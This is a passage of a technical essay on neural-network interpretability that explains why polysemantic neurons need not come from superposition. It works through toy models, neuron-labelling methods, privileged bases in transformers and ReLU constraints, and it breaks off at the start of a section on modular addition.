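# Polysemanticity without superposition: rotated orthogonal features, nonlinear encodings and compositional codes

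## What do polysemanticity and superposition mean, and why are they not the same?

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through an activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it, would be much easier if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that many neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 do, such as those that detect curves. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to things with nothing obvious in common. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) mentions vision neurons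 that fire for both poetry and dice. Researchers also apply the word to attention heads, the components of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that carry information from one position in a text to another.

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemanticity. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Chan wrote his post because he kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who used the two terms interchangeably. They are easy to confuse because superposition does produce polysemantic neurons. But polysemanticity is something we observe in a network, and superposition is a claim about how the network stores information. Other ways of storing information could also produce polysemantic neurons.

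### Features, directions and the neuron axes

For each input, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional vector space called the activation space. The number m is the layer's width.

The word "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second requires a feature to be a property that people understand, which excludes any chemical structure that a protein-folding network might discover before chemists do. The third, their working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Researchers still disagree. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)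 lists single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes of circuits among the things they call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Part of the disagreement may be verbal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses an argument by Williams that people conflate the vehicle of a representation (the thing inside the network that carries the information) with its content (what the information is about).

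A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is in French". To represent a feature, the network takes a vector in activation space, called the feature direction, scales it by the feature's value, and adds it to the layer's other activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". This kind of representation is linear because the activations are a linear function of the feature values, even if the features themselves are very complicated functions of the input.

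Two tools rely on this picture. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to predict a named property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each of its learned units, or latents, is a candidate feature that still needs to be confirmed.

A feature direction may or may not line up with a neuron. In a word embedding, there is no reason to expect it to, because we could multiply all the vectors by an invertible matrix M and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹, and the model would compute exactly what it did before, along different axes. The same is true of the residual stream, the running sum to which a transformer's layers add their outputs. But where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, this change of axes no longer preserves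 what the model computes, so the neuron axes are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition. They count a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and if intervening on those activations changes the behaviour tied to both. The definition does not mention how many features the layer holds or the angles between their directions. It does require a prior list of concepts, so whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what the observer counts as two concepts rather than one.

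### Two definitions of superposition

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion of superposition to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings. Under the best-known definition, a layer is in superposition if it linearly represents more features than it has dimensions. An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must then overlap. In a wide layer, the overlap can be small even with a great many features, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

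The more recent definition goes by geometry. Write the values of d features as a list f, and let W be a matrix with m rows and d columns, whose columns w₁, …, w_d are the feature directions. The layer's activation vector is then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

A decoder is any function that takes h and returns an estimate of every feature value. Its score on one feature is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of that feature. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, adopt the definition of Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

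- Overlap: for every feature i in the set there is another feature j in the set whose direction is not perpendicular to it, so that ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ ≠ 0.
- Recovery: a single decoder achieves R² ≥ 1 − ε on every feature in the set, for a stated tolerance ε.

The overlap condition concerns feature directions, not neurons, and Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show why. In a two-neuron layer with one feature per neuron, the two feature directions lie along the neuron axes. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, though, so there is no superposition. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it restores one feature per neuron.

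Under the recovery condition, having more feature directions than dimensions is not enough for superposition. If a ten-dimensional space represents a hundred independent features that are constantly active, their contributions mix and no decoder can separate them.

Count and geometry usually agree, but they can differ when a layer has at least as many dimensions as features. Suppose two features share two dimensions, with w₁ along the first axis and w₂ halfway between the axes. The activations are h₁ = f₁ + f₂/√2 and h₂ = f₂/√2. The directions overlap, so the overlap condition holds, yet both features can be recovered exactly, as f₂ = √2 h₂ and f₁ = h₁ − h₂. The features are therefore in superposition by the geometric definition but not by the count, because they don't outnumber the dimensions. Prieto and colleagues assume more features than dimensions in the layer as a whole, but Shi and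 colleagues point out that a set meeting both conditions may be smaller than the width. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives an algebraic test that agrees with the count here. Under that test, features are in superposition when WᵀW, the matrix of all products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, has no inverse, and in this example it has one. WᵀW also has no inverse when the network simply ignores a feature, because that feature's column in W is zero.

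A layer can also meet the count condition without meeting the recovery condition, if it has more feature directions than dimensions but no decoder can recover all the features. To keep the two questions apart, Shi and colleagues define a packing degree as the largest number of features that satisfy both conditions for a given kind of decoder, divided by the number of dimensions, m. A value above 1 is impossible with perpendicular directions. It captures what is distinctive about superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, which is that the features overlap but remain readable, and there are too many for any rotation to give each its own axis.

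What overlap costs depends on the data. Suppose a decoder reads feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ. It obtains

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + the sum over all other features j of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ.

The sum is the interference, and for independent features it is noise. Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can help reconstruct them. They trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in chunks of Wikipedia text. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words tend to occur together. A purely linear decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions if the features are correlated enough; otherwise, the decoder needs a nonlinearity.

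### Two features in one dimension

Let two features f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and let the layer have a single dimension in which it stores

h = f₁ − f₂.

The feature directions are +1 and −1, exact opposites, so they overlap as much as two directions can. Consider a decoder that estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h):

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
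|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder is right in the first three rows and wrong in the last. When both features are active they cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when neither is. No cleverer decoder could tell the two cases apart. The mean squared error on each feature is therefore p², and since each feature has variance p(1 − p),

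R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.01, R² is about 0.99. It falls to about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and to zero at p = 0.5. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, one dimension can represent two features as long as p is no more than about 0.048.

A linear decoder cannot do this at any level of rarity. It has to estimate f₁ as a constant plus a multiple of h, and the best such estimate is p + h/2. When f₁ is active alone, the estimate comes out near one half instead of one. When f₂ is active alone it comes out near minus one half, although the correct answer is zero. The trouble is that h varies exactly as much because of f₂ as because of f₁, and a straight line has no means of discarding the negative side. The squared correlation between f₁ and h is

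[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2,

and p has disappeared from the result. Rarer features make the errors rarer, but they shrink the variance at the same rate, so R² stays at one half.

Shi and colleagues observe that a mediocre linear probe score does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent. A linear probe trained on this layer would account for only half the variance of either feature, while a single ReLU neuron in the next layer could recover the same feature almost perfectly.

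Because of this cancellation, storing both features gives a total squared error of 2p². If the network instead kept f₁ intact and always output zero for f₂, the error would be p. Storing both therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and a much lower error when the features are rare.

### What networks learn when features outnumber dimensions

The main result of *Toy Models of Superposition* is that small networks learn to use superposition. This was not guaranteed, since training doesn't always find a solution that is good in theory. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs with twenty features, each zero with some probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the twenty values into five dimensions, h = Wf, and reconstructed them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. The loss weighted errors on some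 features more heavily than errors on others. For comparison, they trained the same network without the final ReLU.

Without the ReLU, the network always represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network behaved like its linear counterpart. As they became rarer, it began to store extra features, starting with the less important ones, at first in opposite pairs like the one worked out above. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition. In a smaller demonstration with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two perpendicular features when the features were dense, four in two opposite pairs at 80 per cent sparsity, and all five in a pentagon at 90 per cent.

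The difference comes from the loss. In the linear network, the loss rewards representing each feature and penalises every overlap in proportion to its square, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², and this balance never favours representing more features than there are dimensions. With a ReLU, when only feature i is active, at value 1, its effect on the estimate of feature j is ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ). A negative overlap then adds nothing to the loss, and neither does a small positive one if the network has learned a negative offset to absorb it. As sparsity increases, inputs with a single active feature come to outnumber those with several, so the ReLU removes these penalties more often. With two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of the second one, and found that the best solution jumped from ignoring a feature to storing both in opposite directions.

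This showed that superposition happens in trained networks, but not how often it happens in the ones people use. The experimenters chose the features, made them independent and sparse, and could read W directly after training. With a language model, nobody starts out with the list f or the matrix W. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they proposed to test their theory by asking whether its predictions fit what people observe about polysemanticity. That test depends on how closely polysemanticity is linked to superposition. If polysemantic neurons have other causes as well, finding them is weaker evidence of superposition.

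### Three ways to have one without the other

Superposition implies polysemanticity by simple counting. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several. Chan's argument concerns the converse. He points out that the superposition hypothesis makes two claims: that features correspond to directions, and that there are more of them than dimensions. Polysemantic neurons can appear when either claim is false, and he describes three ways:

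- The layer represents no more features than it has dimensions, along perpendicular directions, but those directions do not coincide with the neurons.
- The network encodes a feature nonlinearly, so that its value is not the amount of activation along any one fixed direction.
- The network identifies an input by a combination of units, much as binary digits spell out a number, and no reasonably short list of features describes what the units are doing.

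Features that lie off the neuron axes contradict only the claim about numbers, while a nonlinear encoding contradicts the claim about directions. The combination of units is the most radical case, because there may be no list f to write down at all. Chan has in mind something like a dense code, which gives each item an arbitrary pattern over all the units. But combinations of units can be easier to interpret than that. Olah (2023), who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, treats composition and superposition as two separate ideas within the older notion of a distributed representation.

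Chan had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he said he did not clearly understand what one would involve. He also said he wrote the post in about twelve hours. He thought superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity. He considered incidental polysemanticity one of the most likely alternatives. In this case, training settles on an imperfect solution that leaves features mixed even though there are enough neurons for all of them. He considered binary-digit codes conceptually possible, but the known constructions need weights too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

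The post makes a logical point and leaves the empirical one open. The logical point still matters in practice, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Chan imagines a layer of width 10,000 in a world with ten million features. If the layer represents only ten of them, a researcher can hope to find a linear transformation that recovers all ten, but if it represents a million, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Much work on "disentangled" representations, which aims to separate the underlying factors of variation in data, assumes a small number of factors, so it addresses the easier problem.

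Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders, which were built to deal with superposition, have extracted millions of features from such models, many of them far easier to interpret than single neurons. This does not prove that the models use superposition, because the same methods can recover interpretable features where there is none.

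## How does one establish that a neuron really responds to unrelated things?

Before explaining why a neuron is polysemantic, researchers have to show that it is. They usually start by labelling the neuron, which means describing the inputs that activate it. If the best description is a list of unrelated things, they call the neuron polysemantic. This can go wrong if the description is inaccurate or the listed things are related after all.

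### How researchers label neurons

The simplest method is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network and look at the few that activate the neuron most. This misses whatever the neuron does at lower activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes vision neurons with several roles that the strongest examples alone do not reveal. Some neurons represent different concepts at different activation levels.

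Top examples also don't show how often inputs that fit a label activate the neuron. If the twenty strongest images all show dogs, the label "dogs" describes what activates the neuron most strongly, but most dogs might still leave it inactive. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, points out that studies using crowdworkers to judge labels typically don't test this either, because they show the workers only the strongest examples.

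A second method compares the neuron with a fixed set of concepts that people have labeled in the data. It gives a numerical score but can only find concepts in the set. In the third method, a language model reads some texts that activate the neuron and writes an explanation. Another model uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A poor score may result from errors by either model, even if the neuron has a simple description.

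### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a fixed concept set to study the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. The layer has 512 neurons, and the concept set had 1,105 concepts. They counted a neuron as active at the 0.5 per cent of image locations where its activation was highest, and compared those locations with the ones that a concept covers:

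IoU = (locations where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (locations where at least one of these is true).

The score, intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Earlier work had looked for the best single concept, while Mu and Andreas also searched for formulas that join up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. One apparent bullring detector turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields.

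They then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 per cent were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas whose terms seemed unrelated. One of these neurons had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images showed that it detects vertical rails, which were missing from the concept set. Someone who read only the formulas would have counted 68 of the 128 neurons as polysemantic instead of 40.

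Even the best formulas found matched the neurons poorly. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best candidates at each step of the search, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this may miss the best formula. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the method to lower activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses annotations made by a model, so a researcher who notices vertical rails can add them to the list.

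### Explanations written by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. According to Chan, 5,203 neurons, about 1.7 per cent of the total, had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activations.

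The other 98 per cent aren't necessarily polysemantic. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and average scores rose with the capability of the model that wrote them. A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the same neurons activated on all and only the texts that mention the stated concept, and whether intervening on a neuron changed how GPT-2 handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

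Some of the difficulty seems to come from using neurons as the units. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the OpenAI team also searched one layer for directions whose activations would be easy to predict from an explanation. Those directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This fits the idea that features lie off the neuron axes, whether or not they outnumber the dimensions. But the search optimised the same score that was used in the comparison. That score was also calculated on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, and this kind of sampling fails the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). Those checks test whether a score gets worse when a concept's labels are incomplete or include wrong examples.

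More recent methods allow several concepts per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate a neuron into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. One GPT-2 neuron, previously labelled "possibly monosemantic", received descriptions as varied as quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

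PRISM tests a description by comparing the neuron's activations on newly generated texts that fit the description and on control texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 neurons, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single GPT-4 explanation, but the average over all five was 0.65. Even when the descriptions were generated from clusters of random sentences, the best one scored 0.68, so part of the advantage comes from taking the best of five. This type of score also fails the checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

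PRISM always makes five clusters, so it measures polysemanticity by how much their descriptions differ. For the human check on this measure, one co-author rated six cases. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of clusters vary and found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in the sampled layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Chan cites a count by Geva and colleagues, who in 2020 found 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

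These counts depend on some fine distinctions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, causation and the use of prepositions are separate concepts, although a phrase like "because of" involves both.

A neuron with several meanings across a large corpus may still have a clear role in one task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, where an activation function acts on each neuron separately. About 100 of these neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

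### Random directions can look just as coherent

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random linear combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues made a similar comparison in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer. Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on one of the 768 coordinates, which the paper calls neurons. Others contained the sentences farthest along a random direction, or sentences picked at random.

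| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.80 |
| Farthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 5.05 |

The patterns also changed from one collection to another. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs, while those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events with dates. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

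Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences farthest along the same direction are of different kinds in each collection. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap. An apparent second meaning may therefore come from sentences that activate the neuron much less than those that suggested the first.

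Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly warned that a neuron can look simpler than it is. The same effect can also make a count of meanings misleading. If random directions have as many patterns as neurons do, the count reflects how the sentences are arranged rather than anything special about the neurons. This result does not automatically extend to MLP neurons. The coordinates in this experiment belong to the layer's output vector and have no activation function of their own, so there was less reason to expect them to beat random directions.

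A more demanding test checks whether a concept becomes steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increases. Bolukbasi and colleagues used individual words as stand-ins for concepts and found such trends for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection of texts. Only 7.4 per cent showed a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

### One word with several meanings

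A neuron that activates for both a lender and a riverside might seem to combine two unrelated concepts. It might also just respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these possibilities by comparing pairs of sentences in which the word, the meaning, both or neither stayed the same. They used 407 nouns and verbs with two distinct senses and measured the MLP activations at the word itself. The examples in this table are illustrative:

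| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as lender, twice: most overlap | "bank" as lender and as riverside: second most |
| Different word | "car" and "automobile": third | "bank" and "violin": least overlap |

In all nine models they tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity, which is higher when two activation vectors point in more similar directions, was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To compare layers, they used the ratio

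The ratio R compares the overlap from sharing a word with the overlap from sharing a meaning: R = (overlap from the same word with different meanings − overlap from different words with the same meaning) / (overlap when both are the same − overlap when both differ).

A positive R means the word matters more than the meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It was already 0.71 in the word embeddings, before the first layer. Much of the effect is therefore present in the input, and later layers reduce it.

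This affects how many neurons count as polysemantic, but perhaps not by much. Among pairs of inputs with ambiguous words that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57 per cent shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect, they reclassified only 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

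A sparse autoencoder latent that is active on many inputs will fail to distinguish many pairs of meanings, whether or not it detects words. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that one latent encodes word form because it responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words. But that latent was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so the similar responses alone don't establish that it encodes word form.

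### Concepts that the observer doesn't know

A neuron may also represent a single concept that the observer does not recognise. In a comment on Chan's post, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction activates more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic. The vertical-rails neuron is a milder case, because people recognised the concept once they saw the images.

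Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by not requiring a concept to have a natural human description. But if any unknown concept will do, the objection applies to every polysemantic neuron, since "poetry or dice" could also be called one concept. It is more useful to test whether the proposed concept predicts new responses. If the direction tracks entropy, it should also activate more when ice melts, even though the temperature stays constant and no gases mix.

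Intervening on a neuron may not show whether the things it responds to are unrelated. Its outgoing weights are fixed, so at a given activation it sends the same signal to the next layer whether it is responding to warming or to mixing. A researcher who cannot find a unifying concept has shown only that the neuron is polysemantic relative to the concepts they considered.

### What a claim of polysemanticity should show

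To claim that a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, A and B, a researcher should show at least that:

- A and B each activate the neuron strongly when the other is absent, relative to its whole range of activation and in more than one collection of data.
- New examples of each concept activate it, while similar examples without either concept do not.
- The responses persist when the examples of A and B share no word or visual pattern.
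- The same procedure finds fewer or weaker combinations along random directions in the same layer. Otherwise the neuron may still respond to A and B, but the mixture is not specific to it.
- "A or B" predicts its activations on new inputs better than any single concept the researcher can propose.

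## How can features with orthogonal directions share neurons?

The simplest way to get polysemantic neurons without superposition is the 45-degree rotation described earlier. To put numbers on it, suppose a two-neuron layer starts with h₁ = f₁ and h₂ = f₂. Turning both feature directions anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives

w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2,

and the activations become

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

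The last two columns of this table project the activations back onto w₁ and w₂:

| f₁ | f₂ | h₁ | h₂ | (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | (h₂ − h₁)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3 | 1 |

Each neuron now responds to both features. The inputs that activate the second neuron most strongly include some with a high f₁ and others with a high f₂. But the projections return both features exactly, even when they occur together. The same is true in any number of dimensions. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, WᵀW is the identity matrix, so Wᵀh = WᵀWf = f. A decoder can therefore recover perpendicular features however common they are, whereas features in superposition usually have to be rare or correlated to be recovered.

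### Preferred axes in the residual stream

We should expect this kind of mixing in a transformer's residual stream, because the architecture gives the stream no privileged basis. In a stream with d coordinates, a feature in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate, or about 3 per cent when d is 1,280. Every coordinate would then carry a little of every feature, even if the model had only ten features. So a residual stream coordinate that responds to many things is very weak evidence of superposition.

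Trained models don't quite match this picture. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in a test batch.

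They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If every feature lies in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

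Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two explanations. The first was layer normalisation, a rescaling step that treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the heavy tails remained. The second was rounding error, which might make some axes more convenient than others, but rotating a finished model barely changed its loss. They also trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. When every layer used the same rotation, the heavy tails appeared instead in the coordinates in which the layers did their computation.

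That left Adam, a widely used optimiser, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike, it stayed near zero. They compared the two optimisers at the same loss, which Adam reached in about one-sixteenth as many steps.

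So training can create preferred axes even where the architecture has none. This falls far short of one coordinate per feature. A layer with 60 outliers would still have more than 1,200 ordinary coordinates, and the experiments on the 200-million-parameter model did not show what the outliers represent. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that sparse autoencoder features align with the outlier coordinates in their model.

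### What a ReLU rules out

Rotation is harder in a layer of ReLU neurons. In the second row of the table above, the first neuron has an activation of −0.71, which a ReLU cannot produce. In fact, perpendicular features cannot share neurons at all under these four assumptions:

- The activations cannot be negative.
- The features cannot be negative.
- The baseline is zero, meaning that all activations are zero when no feature is active.
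- Each feature sometimes occurs alone.

When feature i occurs alone, the activation vector is h = fᵢwᵢ. Since fᵢ is positive and h has no negative entries, wᵢ has none either. The same goes for wⱼ. Their inner product is the sum, over all neurons, of the two features' weights multiplied together. No term in this sum is negative, so if the features are orthogonal, every term must be zero. At least one of the two features therefore has a weight of zero at each neuron, which means they share no neurons.

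Under these assumptions, a shared neuron means that some feature directions overlap. It doesn't mean that there are more features than neurons, since even two features in two dimensions can overlap.

In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a layer of five ReLU neurons had to transmit ten nonnegative features. At low sparsity, each neuron in the best networks represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic.

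Relaxing the assumptions makes sharing possible again. Suppose the features lie between 0 and 1, their directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). Then

h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and h₂ = 1 + (f₁ − f₂)/√2.

The second activation never falls below 0.29, so the ReLU never cuts anything off. Subtracting the baseline and projecting recovers both features exactly. Something similar happened in the toy models when the hidden neurons had a learned offset. Training made all the offsets positive, and the neurons behaved linearly. The experimenters saw this as a flaw in their setup, because a network that only has to reproduce its inputs doesn't need a hidden ReLU. But it shows how a ReLU layer can lose its preferred axes. If the neurons always stay above zero, rotating the features loses no information.

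Features that never occur alone can also share neurons. If f₂ is never larger than f₁, as might happen when f₁ means "animal" and f₂ means "dog", the same two directions work with a baseline of zero. The first neuron then responds most to dogs, and the second responds more to other animals than to dogs.

If a signed feature, which can be positive or negative, occurred alone with a zero baseline, it would have to push a neuron below zero at one of its two signs. Either a baseline or another feature that is always active at the same time has to keep the activations from going negative.

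Not every activation function has the same limit. GELU, which many transformers use, can go slightly below zero, to about −0.17. Gated layers, common in recent language models, multiply two values together and can produce large activations of either sign, so the argument above does not apply to them.

### Multiplying two numbers with four neurons

A small network that multiplies two numbers shows how signed features can share ReLU neurons. In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan trained four neurons to approximate x times y, where x and y are independent draws from a normal distribution. The method rests on the identity

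(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy,

which turns a product into a difference of squares. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with straight line segments. In an idealised version of the network, the neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(−x − y), h₃ = ReLU(x − y), h₄ = ReLU(y − x).

At x = 2 and y = 1, the identity gives 9 − 1 = 8, which is four times the product. The activations are (3, 0, 1, 0). Adding the first two gives |x + y| = 3, and adding the last two gives |x − y| = 1. These V-shaped functions approximate the squares, and their difference is 2, which equals the product. But the approximation is crude. At x = y = 3, the difference is 6, while the product is 9. More neurons would allow more line segments and a closer fit. Chan found qualitatively similar solutions with different random seeds, data distributions and training settings, although the approximation to the square varied a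 lot with the data.

A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that the first neuron responds to a high x and also to a high y. Since x and y are independent, the neuron looks polysemantic. But both can be read from the layer exactly, along with two other quantities:

| Quantity | Readout | Value at x = 2, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄)/2 | (3 − 0 + 1 − 0)/2 = 2 |
| y | (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄)/2 | (3 − 0 − 1 + 0)/2 = 1 |
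| Absolute value of x + y | h₁ + h₂ | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Absolute value of x − y | h₃ + h₄ | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The four readout vectors are perpendicular. The inner product of the vectors for x and y, for example, is proportional to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Four quantities fit into four dimensions without interference, so there is no superposition.

The absolute values make this possible with ReLUs. At x = 2 and y = 0, the activations are (2, 0, 2, 0). The contribution of x is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the two absolute values together contribute (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises the negative entries to zero. Since |x + y| and |x − y| are both zero only when x and y are both zero, a nonzero x always occurs with at least one nonzero absolute value.

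### Modular addition

This kind of multiplication also seems to occur in networks trained to do modular addition. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on this task and worked out the algorithm it had learned.

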